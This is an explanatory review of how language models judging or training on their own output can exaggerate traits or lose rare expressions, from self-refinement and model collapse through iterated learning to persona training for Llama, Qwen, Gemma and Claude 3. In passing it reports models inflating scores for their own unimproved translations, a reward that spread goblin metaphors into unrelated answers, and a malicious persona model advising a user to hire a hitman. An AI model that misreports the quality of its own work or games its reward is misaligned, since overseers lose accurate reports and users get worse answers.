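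Perplexity only weakly predicts which answer a judge will choose. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied judges choosing between answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. This result does not suggest that judges simply pick the most predictable text, although answers in two languages differ in many ways that two drafts by the same model do not.

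### When self-assigned scores rise faster than quality

Self-preference is a bigger problem when a model repeatedly acts on its own judgments. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied *self-refinement*, in which a model criticises its own answer, revises it, and keeps the revision only if it gives the new version a higher score. The method involves no training, but its selection step resembles self-filtering.

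GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba into English and revised the translations ten times. Scores run from −25 for a translation full of serious errors to 0 for a perfect one. A human rater scored 50 examples from the start and the end, and found no measurable improvement for any model. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 points at the end. The overestimate grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

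One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. In two revisions, it replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "he added" with "he elaborated", but didn't fix the mistranslation. GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

As the revisions went on, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand by an automatic measure, but they did not become more accurate, which is what the models were supposed to be scoring. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had the models paraphrase translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After paraphrasing, all three models rated the text higher relative to its actual quality than before, mainly because its quality had dropped while they scored the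 new wording as an improvement.

The same models improved their translations with each revision when they received accurate outside feedback, in which a scoring program that had access to a correct translation pointed out the errors. A larger model also helped somewhat. Llama 2's overrating levelled off after five revisions in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the two smaller versions. These are all old models, and current ones may well judge translations better. But the mechanism needs only a score that rewards something other than the intended quality, so it can occur in newer models too.

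### Choosing among one's own drafts

Nearly all of these experiments compare a model's text with text by others. In self-filtering, the model chooses among its own drafts, so a preference for its own writing over others' does not show which draft it will keep.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues came closer to this case. Three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence, scored them, and kept the highest-scoring one. The table shows how much the models overrated their translations, on the same 25-point scale.

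| Drafts per sentence | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the rise as the models' growing bias towards their own output. But choosing the highest of many imperfect scores would produce a rise even without such a bias. Suppose 32 drafts are equally good and their scores differ only by random error. The highest-scoring draft is then the one with the largest upward error, and on average it is overrated by about two standard deviations. The experiment therefore shows that a model's scores for its selected drafts become less trustworthy as the pool grows, but not that the model selects its most typical phrasing.

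Huang and colleagues' study of sharpening involves choosing a model's most typical drafts, but the researchers imposed that rule and did not ask the models which drafts they preferred.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect on a single phrase could be much smaller than self-preference between models. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability as the average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters, or about 100 tokens. Text from a judge's own family scored 0.69 higher than text from other families. If two 100-token drafts differ only in their opening, and one opening is five times as likely as the other, their total log-probabilities differ by log 5, or 1.61. Their averages therefore differ by 0.016, less than a fortieth of the gap between families.

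As with the typicality bias of human raters, much depends on whether the judge responds to a draft's total log-probability or its average per token. With a = 1, one round of selection raises the phrase in the example with 95 alternatives from 5% to 21% if the judge responds to the total, but only to 5.1% if it responds to the average. Real drafts differ in many places at once, so selection could still favour a more typical style overall while hardly affecting any one expression.

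The instructions to the judge may matter more than either. In character training, a model may have to pick the draft that best shows curiosity, and "What a fascinating question" is an obvious sign of it. A judge could reward the phrase for that reason alone, regardless of how likely it would be to write the phrase itself. The phrase would then become more common in the selected drafts, as it would with any scorer that favours it, and replacing the judge with an unrelated model might not help.

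## How is exaggeration related to the loss of rare outputs in model collapse?

As a favourite phrase becomes more common, it displaces other expressions, and the rarest may disappear. Rare expressions also disappear when no phrase is favoured, because each round of training uses a limited number of drafts. Researchers regard this random loss as a main cause of model collapse, and it behaves differently from exaggeration.

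### How rare expressions disappear by chance

Suppose a developer samples N drafts at temperature 1 and keeps them all, and the model refits them perfectly. If an expression appears in a share f of the model's answers, the probability that no draft contains it is

(1 − f)^N

If an expression has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each draft, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 drafts. With 10,000 drafts, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A model that fits the drafts perfectly gives a missing expression zero probability, so the expression cannot return in a later round.

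An expression that survives usually ends up with a different rate. If the 1,000 drafts contain it twice by chance, its rate doubles to 0.2%, and the next round starts from there. Averaged over many runs, the rate stays at 0.1%, because an expression's expected share of a sample equals its share in the model. After ten rounds, the expression has vanished in about 84% of runs, so its average rate in the others is about 0.6%, six times its starting level. A developer who saw only one run where the expression survived might suspect a biased scorer, although no step in the loop selects for the expression.

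With 2,100 texts per round, chance typically moves a phrase that appears in 2% of them by about 0.3 percentage points. In Liu and Han's run at a temperature of 0.7, the phrase "In addition to being" gained 1.4 points in one round and 2.9 in the next, far more than chance would normally produce.

Common expressions also drift, but they take much longer to disappear. With N drafts, each round multiplies the chance that two random answers use different expressions by 1 − 1/N on average. With 1,000 drafts, that chance takes about 690 rounds to halve. Eventually only one expression remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the general result that, for a language model trained only on its own output, the chance that a given outcome takes over equals its starting share. This follows because an outcome's average share across runs stays constant. If an expression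 starts at 10% and must end at either 0% or 100%, its average can only stay at 10% if it ends at 100% in one run out of ten.

Mode-seeking adds a consistent shift to these random changes. With 1,000 drafts per round, chance moves the share of a phrase that appears in 10% of them up or down by about one percentage point each round. A step that multiplies the phrase's odds by 1.2 adds 1.8 points in the first round and raises the share again in every later round. After ten rounds, these increases bring the phrase to 41% of drafts, whereas chance alone would typically have moved it by about three points.

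Exaggeration and the loss of rare outputs also reinforce each other. In the earlier example with 95 alternatives at 1% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 never reduces an alternative's probability to zero, but by the fourth round each has an expected share of only 0.11% of the drafts. If that round has 1,000 drafts, each alternative has a one-in-three chance of not appearing, so about 32 of the 95 disappear. At its original share of 1%, an alternative would be missing from 1,000 drafts less than once in 20,000 rounds.

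### What researchers mean by model collapse

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) credits the finite-sampling account to Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term "model collapse" in 2023. Xie and Hu explain that this account also includes errors that can arise when a model is unable to represent the true distribution, or when training fails to find the best version the model could represent.

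Shumailov and colleagues distinguished two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution (its rare outputs). In late collapse, it mixes up distinct parts of the distribution and ends up with one that hardly resembles the original.

Other researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the model's error on real data to increase at all, to increase catastrophically, or to grow without limit. Others require a change in the shape of the distribution, such as the loss of rare outputs, the loss of nearly all variety, or the appearance of text that the original model would never have written. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the term when larger training sets no longer improve the model, and show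 that this can happen when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

None of the eight definitions counts a trait becoming more common as collapse. A trait's level and its variety can change separately. Suppose a judge scores answers for effusiveness, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In each round, a developer draws 100 scores from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in this kind of loop, the spread shrinks towards zero while the mean wanders at random. The wandering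 mean, rather than the vanishing tails, makes the average squared distance from the original curve grow without limit.

After ten rounds, the mean has typically moved about three points up or down and the variance has typically fallen by about 10%. Random drift of this size would fall far short of the 15-point rise that Roe and colleagues count as amplification.

Averages can also hide the loss of variety in the effusiveness example. The variance averaged over all possible runs stays constant even though nearly every run loses its variety, because a few runs become far more varied. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single run, since developers can rarely repeat a long training process many times. *Context Collapse* (2026) also argues for looking at what almost every run does rather than the average.

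Schaeffer and colleagues think the most alarming predictions about model collapse do not apply to pretraining. Many of those predictions assume that developers discard all earlier data in each round and train only on the latest model's output, whereas in practice real and generated data accumulate. Character training could come closer to this assumption, because a developer may well fine-tune on text from the newest model alone. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the loss of rare data is a real threat, and this loss is the part of model collapse that matters most for a persona.

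### Cutting and narrowing the tail

*A Tale of Tails* describes two ways generated data can lose its rare items. The analysis assumes that items follow *Zipf's law*, where the probability of the item with rank i is proportional to i^(−b). If b is 1.5, the top item is 1,000 times as likely as the item ranked 100th.

*Tail cutting* removes every item beyond some rank k. Top-k and top-p sampling do this deliberately, and a limited sample does it by chance. A sample of N₀ items will usually contain only those that it can be expected to include at least once. Ignoring constant factors, it therefore reaches down to a rank of about

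k ≈ N₀^(1/b)

With b at 1.5, a million examples reach down to about rank 10,000.

Dohmatob and colleagues then consider a simple learner that answers correctly only on items it has seen. If it trains on N examples from a source whose tail ends at rank k, its error on real data is roughly

N^(−(b−1)/b) + k^(−(b−1))

They call this a double scaling law. The first term covers items missing by chance from the N examples, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The second covers everything beyond the cut, which no amount of generated data can supply. If b is 1.5 and k is 10,000, both terms are about 0.01 for a million examples. With a billion examples, the first falls to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.01.

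When each generation is trained on N₀ examples from the one before, Dohmatob and colleagues add the same loss for each generation, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. This probably overstates the later losses if sampling is purely random, because the first round removes many of the most vulnerable items. In the example with 1,000 drafts, 37% of the expressions that start at 0.1% vanish in the first round, and another 16% of the original expressions vanish in the second.

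To test the theory on a language model, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage, had it generate the next 32, and trained the next generation on the output. The first set of generated passages was still useful for training, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. They used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.9 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

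*Tail narrowing* keeps every item but makes the rare ones rarer still. Low temperature has this effect, because raising each probability to the power 1/T gives

(i^(−b))^(1/T) = i^(−b/T)

Sampling at temperature T changes the exponent from b to b/T. At a temperature of 0.75, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 2, which makes the top item 10,000 times as likely as the 100th, up from 1,000 times. If the model is refit perfectly to these samples and sampled again at the same temperature, the exponent rises to 2.67 and the ratio to about 215,000.

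Dohmatob and colleagues give the same formula, but they write that narrowing happens at temperatures above 1 and treat a smaller exponent as a sign of a narrower tail. Both statements conflict with the formula, because a temperature above 1 lowers the exponent, which makes rare items more common.

With the direction corrected, their equations show that narrowing slows learning without stopping it. If the generated data has exponent b/T, the error shrinks with the amount of data, N, as N^(−(b−1)T/b). When b is 1.5, a learner needs eight times as much data to halve its error when learning from real text, and 16 times as much when learning from text generated at a temperature of 0.75.

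### Learners who bring their own preferences

The calculations so far assume that a model learns only from the drafts, but it begins fine-tuning with preferences from pretraining, which influence what it learns from limited data. The theory of *iterated learning*, from research on how languages evolve, describes this effect. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the behaviour of an earlier learner and then produces the examples for the next.

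*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a drawing experiment that shows the effect in people. Each participant copied an abstract drawing, and the next participant copied that copy. When people could see the drawing as they copied it, the drawings changed but stayed as complex as the original, so copying errors alone did not simplify them. When people had to draw from memory, the drawings became simpler along the chain. People's memory was biased towards simple shapes, perhaps too slightly to notice in one copy, and repeated copying made the bias visible.

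To analyse such chains, Griffiths and Kalish assumed in 2007 that learners follow Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the pattern behind the data d, and the *prior*, P(h), is how probable the learner considers h before seeing any data. The result depends on how the learner chooses a hypothesis after applying the rule. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the early work by Griffiths and Kalish and by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths as showing that learners who sample a hypothesis according to its probability always converge on the prior. Learners who instead pick the most probable hypothesis can amplify a weak preference.

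Suppose a learner must decide from a single answer whether an assistant is curious or reserved. The learner's prior is 60% curious and 40% reserved. A curious assistant gives a curious-sounding answer 55% of the time, and a reserved one does so 45% of the time.

- If the answer sounds curious, the probability that the assistant is curious rises to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.18), or 65%.
- If the answer sounds reserved, the probability falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.22), or 55%.

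Depending on what a learner saw, the probability of "curious" is 65% or 55%. A learner that picks the likeliest hypothesis chooses "curious" in both cases, so every assistant in the chain is curious from the first learner onwards. A learner that samples chooses "curious" 65% or 55% of the time, and in the long run 60% of the assistants in the chain are curious. Both learners have the same prior and see the same kind of evidence, so the difference comes from how they choose a hypothesis.

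The sampler would also reproduce the prior with other numbers. Its chain alternates between drawing data that fit a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis that fits the data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, note that this is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The sampler corresponds to faithful copying at temperature 1, and the maximiser corresponds to greedy decoding, except that it chooses an overall disposition instead of a token.

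For maximisers, the strength of a preference may hardly matter. Kirby reports a model in which a strong preference for regular grammar and a barely detectable one produced the same final distribution of languages. In the curiosity example, the chain ends up curious 100% of the time whether the prior is 56% or 90%. But with a prior of 54%, a reserved answer would outweigh the prior, and the chain would be curious only half the time.

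More data weakens the amplification. If the maximiser with the 60% prior is given three answers instead of one, three reserved answers in a row change its choice. In the long run, 90% of the assistants are then curious. The preference for regular grammar in the model Kirby reports also grew more when learners saw less data.

A learner can also expect a language to stick to one form without favouring any particular form, as in the work by Reali and Griffiths that *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses. Such a learner could push an assistant towards a catchphrase, but chance would determine which one.

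Unlike pure resampling, the theory assumes that each learner starts from the same prior, so an expression missing from the data can come back if the prior still allows it. A developer creates similar conditions by fine-tuning the same base model in every round. If the developer keeps training the latest model instead, its preferences change along with the data, and there is no fixed prior to counteract the change.

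### Do language models amplify their own preferences?

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They prove that the chain settles on a hypothesis favoured by the prior, but they assume that each learner picks its most likely hypothesis. Their proof therefore doesn't show that a model which samples faithfully would exaggerate anything.

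The first experiments used prompts instead of training. A model saw examples of objects that did or did not switch on a light, stated a rule, and wrote new examples for the next copy of the model. With five objects, there were 243 possible rules. Over the generations, the model's probability concentrated on a single rule, and this happened faster at lower temperatures. When the researchers planted a preference by adding to the prompt a sentence about turning off the screen, later generations increasingly adopted rules in which the screen was off. The preference grew more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence against it.

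In another experiment, one closer to style, a model wrote 20 acronyms with their expansions in each generation, using the previous generation's as examples. Ren and colleagues counted how many acronyms were common English words, which models tend to prefer. The table shows the share in the first set and at the end, when the model saw either all the previous acronyms or only the uncommon ones from the growing collection.

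| Common words at the start | End, model sees all previous acronyms | End, model sees only uncommon ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

In the middle column, the share rose from every starting point, which random drift would not do. The preference persisted in the right-hand column, where the model's examples contained no common words but it still used them for between a fifth and half of its acronyms. By analogy, a model may keep producing a stock opening after a developer filters it out of the persona data.

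Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with repeated rounds of DPO, using another language model to judge which of its responses was more helpful. The responses kept getting longer and ended up much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise responses, length grew more slowly and the responses remained helpful, but a very strong demand for brevity made them less helpful.

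This result fits the theory of iterated learning and the simpler theory of selection equally well. If the judge favours long answers, each round will select for them even if the model started with no such preference. The success of the changed instructions suggests that the judge contributed a good deal to the result.

### Ten generations of Llama 2 and Mistral

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the most detailed test of iterated learning on language models. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. By default, they sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. They ran each condition five times.

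Rare forms declined most. Llama 2's active vocabulary halved, from 28,412 words to 14,209. Guo and colleagues also tracked 50 sentence constructions. The rarest quarter kept 32% of their original entropy, while the most frequent quarter kept 88%. By their measure, simple transitive sentences lasted all ten generations, but rhetorical questions lasted only three. Much of a character's manner depends on devices like the rhetorical question, so a persona might lose its distinctive phrasing long before its grammar deteriorates.

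The share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and by the third generation the model was replacing rare irregular forms such as "wrung" with "wringed". A preference for regular patterns during learning is a better explanation for this than low temperature. Low temperature alone can hardly explain it, because a pretrained model presumably assigns "wrung" a higher probability. The five runs also all ended between 0.85 and 0.89, whereas random drift would have sent them in different directions.

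The table shows Llama 2 after ten generations under different settings. *Construction variety* is the entropy, in bits, of the 50 constructions. *Systematicity* measures how reliably sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It started at 0.41.

| Temperature | Filter | Construction variety | Regular verb forms | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2.61 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
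| 0.8 | None | 3.14 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | None | 3.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | Random 70% | 3.21 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | Best 70% | 4.28 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Lower temperatures led to less variety and more regular verbs, as the theory of mode-seeking predicts. But regular forms also rose from 0.62 to 0.81 at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature sped up a change that also happened without it. The run at a temperature of 1 does not show what faithful copying would do, because top-p presumably still removed unlikely tokens, and the researchers trained on each dataset three times. Sumit and colleagues found that both top-p sampling and repeated training on the same data reduce variety even at a temperature of 1.

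Keeping the best 70% of the passages, as judged by a larger Llama 2 model, preserved much more variety than keeping a random 70%, which made almost no difference. The larger model scored passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were coherent and whether their meaning survived summarising. A judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result for systematicity, so a bias shared by the two Llama models is an unlikely explanation.

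Selection can thus protect variety if the scorer rewards something that varied language provides. Low temperature weakened this protection. With the same filter at a temperature of 0.5, systematicity ended at 0.39 instead of 0.48. Guo and colleagues did not test a scorer that rewards a personality trait, and their filter, which kept 70% of the passages, was much milder than one that keeps one draft in four.

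They regard the changes in systematicity as the best evidence for iterated learning in particular. Without a filter, systematicity rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. The rise also appeared when they started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, so the removal of noise from the original text doesn't explain it. For persona data, the early rise suggests that short tests can mislead, because a measure can improve for several rounds before it gets worse.

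The fall in the Zipf exponent of word frequencies from 1.07 to 0.82, which the study treats as a narrowing of the distribution, is hard to interpret. The formula b/T predicts that low temperature raises the exponent. A lower exponent means that frequency falls more slowly with rank, so the remaining words are used more evenly. The halved vocabulary is clearer evidence of tail loss.

### Where tail loss and trait growth come apart

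A trait can grow considerably before any rare output disappears. In the example with 95 alternatives, one round of best-of-4 with a strict scorer raises the favoured phrase from 5% to 19%. Each alternative falls only from 1% to 0.86%, and the chance that a given one is missing from 1,000 drafts is about 1 in 5,000. A developer who checked only whether rare expressions still appeared would miss the exaggeration.

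A trait can also lose rare expressions without being exaggerated. If it has several, chance may remove most of them while the rest become more frequent, leaving the trait as common as before but less varied. If every expression of a trait is rare, the trait itself may vanish, as with the assistant whose puns are replaced by a plainer ending. A strict scorer can also make a rare quirk dominant, which is the opposite of tail loss for that quirk.

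Increasing the number of drafts from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the random loss of rare outputs much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the exaggeration caused by a low temperature or a biased scorer. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in simulations that a bias can grow without any sampling error. They also trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own text and found that its political slant moved steadily to the right, even when they used methods that reduced model collapse. They identified different sets of neurons associated with the slant and with collapse, which suggests that the two have different causes.

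Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, and then repeatedly on biographies it wrote itself at a temperature of 0.9. The model either continued the opening of a human-written biography or wrote a new one after seeing three human examples. The gender gap in the table measures how differently the model recognises men's and women's professions. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

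| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | General knowledge, continued biographies | Gender gap, new biographies | General knowledge, new biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With continued biographies, the gap grew in the first round while general knowledge hardly changed, which supports the idea that bias can grow first. With new biographies, the gap peaked in the second round, then returned almost to its starting level as the model's knowledge fell to the level of guessing. A trait can rise and then fade as the model breaks down, so measuring only at the end would miss the rise.

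Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity kept improving throughout. This is weak evidence that the model had not degraded, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human text, so the score can improve while the model gets worse. In another test, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences showed no steady trend.

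Mixing in reference data also affects exaggeration and the loss of rare outputs differently. In the Llama 2 experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues, 2% of original text was enough to reduce collapse considerably. Suppose a developer adds the same 2% to a loop that uses a strict scorer to keep the best of four drafts, and the favoured phrase appears in 5% of the reference text. The phrase still levels off at about 98%. If 2% of the reference answers admit to being puzzled, such admissions continue to appear about four times in every 10,000 training examples, so they survive, but users would hardly ever see them.

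## Where do these steps occur in real character training, and what has been seen?

The first openly published method of character training samples its text at a low temperature but does not select among drafts. Anthropic had Claude 3 rank its own drafts. At OpenAI, a reward meant to encourage a playful personality also gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins. These metaphors then appeared in answers to users who had never chosen that personality.

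### Who writes the training text in Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt 11 personas. Some were pleasant, such as the humorous and loving ones, and one was deliberately malicious. For each persona, they wrote a *constitution* of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They revised the wording after testing early models.

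Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered user messages in character. The model in training answered the same messages without the constitution, and DPO used GLM 4.5 Air's answers as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. In the second stage, the resulting model wrote about itself and talked with a copy of itself, and Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on those texts.

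| Text | Writer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | GLM 4.5 Air | Chosen responses in DPO |
| Ordinary answers to the same messages | The model before training | Rejected responses in DPO |
| 10,000 self-reflections, 1,000 for each of ten prompts | The model after DPO | Examples for SFT |
| 2,000 conversations of ten turns | The model after DPO, on both sides | Examples for SFT |

Only the self-reflections and conversations are persona data that the model wrote for its own character. The model also wrote the rejected answers, but DPO trains it away from them. If the model often opened with "What a fascinating question" before training and the teacher never did, the first stage would make that phrase rarer and make phrases the teacher used often more common. The training loss also included a small SFT term on the chosen answers, which gives the model some target for how often to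 use a phrase.

Maiya and colleagues sampled all model-written training text at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They describe no step that ranks or filters the drafts, so best-of-n and self-filtering play no part. In the earlier example of a phrase with a 5% share and 95 alternatives at 1% each, these settings would raise the phrase to about 10% of drafts, with nearly all of the increase coming from the temperature.

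The prompts could also strengthen the character. The first stage had already trained the model to follow the constitution, but the constitution was included in its prompt again when it wrote its self-reflections. Maiya and colleagues then removed the constitution from the training examples. Describing a character again to a model that has absorbed it can strengthen a trait even at a temperature of 1, so if the second stage strengthened a trait, either the prompt or the temperature could be responsible.

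The self-reflection prompts asked for texts such as a diary entry, a letter to an earlier version of the model, and a Wikipedia-style biography. In its biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, including "Always staying chill and composed". A self-description can say that the model always shows a trait, even if its ordinary answers show it only to some degree. Training on such claims might therefore teach a stronger version of the trait than the model had shown in conversation, though nobody has tested this.

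### What one pass changed

A thousand answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble one another, especially at a temperature of 0.7. Maiya and colleagues found that the prose varied far more in the conversations than in the self-reflections. They say this variety led to better writing after fine-tuning and made model collapse less severe, but they give no figures. Many shorter conversations lacked creativity, while longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow. In one conversation they kept, two sarcastic copies of a model gave a detailed analysis of watching paint dry.

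In one small example, training on self-written data weakened a model's default. Before training, Llama wrote very similar haiku, usually about winter, twilight or moonlight. After the first stage of training for the humorous persona, it still wrote about snowflakes. After the second, it wrote a haiku that began "My thoughts are popcorn". This is only one poem, and the model may have replaced one default subject with another.

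To measure character more systematically, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered a real user's message, and a judge model decided which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 judgements, they calculated Elo scores for about 150 traits, with higher scores for traits the model usually picked over others.

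After training, the scores were much more spread out, meaning the models had stronger preferences for and against particular traits. The models also became more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving persona. Qwen had leaned towards methodical and formal behaviour and Gemma towards excitable behaviour, but these differences largely disappeared.

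This agreement is not surprising, because all three models learned from the same constitution and teacher. The teacher was also the judge, so it may have detected its own version of a gentle or supportive answer in all three. The wider spread is a real change, but it doesn't show that the traits were exaggerated. A model that almost always chooses "supportive" over "pedantic" when offered both may still express support in moderation. The test doesn't measure how often or how strongly a trait appears in ordinary answers.

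Another test comes closer to showing what the self-written text added. The original model gave an ordinary answer to a message, the user replied "Tell me more", and a trained model continued from there. The ordinary first answer made the trained model more likely to drop its character. A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation, and the table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

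| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly made the character more persistent. But it also added about 8 million tokens of training text to the first stage's roughly 6 million, and Maiya and colleagues did not compare it with an equal amount of in-character text written by the teacher. The improvement may therefore come from more training in general. They suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of this data.

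### Less exaggerated than prompting and steering

Maiya and colleagues report that their models express traits more coherently and realistically than models given a character by other methods, such as a description in the prompt or *activation steering*. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait. The researchers had a judge choose the more coherent of two in-character answers and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

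| Share of comparisons won by full character training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Against steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Against DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Some steered answers were overdone. When a user suggested that vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama replied in capital letters, followed by a very long chain of hyphenated words. The character-trained version mocked the user in complete sentences. But Maiya and colleagues tuned the steering strength by hand for each model, so a weaker setting might have produced milder sarcasm. They also observed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when given the character in a prompt, and they believe this explains the nearly even result.

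The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the chosen answers. Judge models tend to rate text higher when it is predictable to them, and a model trained on GLM's answers probably writes such text. This could inflate the win rates against prompting and steering. The bias matters less in the comparison with DPO alone, because both versions were trained on GLM's answers.

A response can be coherent and still exaggerate a trait. The direct evidence on exaggeration consists of examples, and these are mixed. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, a malicious GPT-4o model from an earlier study suggested hiring a hitman, while the malicious Llama model asked leading questions about whether the marriage was worth continuing. Llama's answer is more realistic, but the two models differ in much more than character training.

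In another example, a user asked the sarcastic Llama what it most liked to talk about. After DPO alone, it gave a short reply that mocked, among other things, people who still find their cat cute when it wakes them at 4 a.m. After the second stage, it wrote three paragraphs of sarcasm about being an AI with favourite topics, including "How delightfully meta!" Maiya and colleagues see this as the model getting better at commenting on its own character, but a user could reasonably find it more exaggerated than the earlier reply. Their results support the claim that character training exaggerates less than prompting or steering. But they did not measure intensity before and after the second stage, so the results don't show whether the self-written text made a trait stronger than it was after DPO alone.

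They also ran the procedure only once. The loving persona and the flourishing persona, which puts the good of humanity first, mostly kept their general abilities on five standard benchmarks. There was therefore no sign of advanced model collapse, but compounding cannot appear in a single pass.

### How Claude ranked its own answers

The clearest industrial example of self-filtering is the training of Claude 3, in which the model ranked its own responses by how well they fitted its intended traits. Anthropic describes the method as a variant of Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide a model's judgements of responses.

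This kind of ranking sets no limit on how strongly a response should express a trait. If the most obvious display of curiosity always ranks first, the preference model trained on the rankings could learn that more curiosity is always better.

The wording of the traits may have helped to prevent this. One trait combines a wish for warm relationships with users with a warning that users shouldn't see the relationship as more than it is. Another combines openness to many perspectives with a willingness to disagree with views that are unethical, extreme or mistaken. Unlike a bare instruction to be warm, the first trait would give a careful judge a reason to rank a gushing draft lower, because the draft would express warmth but violate the warning.

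Anthropic did not publish how often the model showed each trait before and after this training. It said that many people found Claude 3 more engaging than earlier models, and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be an undesirable trait.

Some observers noticed that Claude 3 Opus often explained its good intentions without being asked. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* connects this habit with character training and quotes an answer in which Opus says it acts "out of a genuine love for humanity". Self-ranking is a plausible cause, because a model ranking its own drafts against a list of good traits would probably favor drafts that declare good motives. Testing this would require the original drafts and rankings, which Anthropic has not released.

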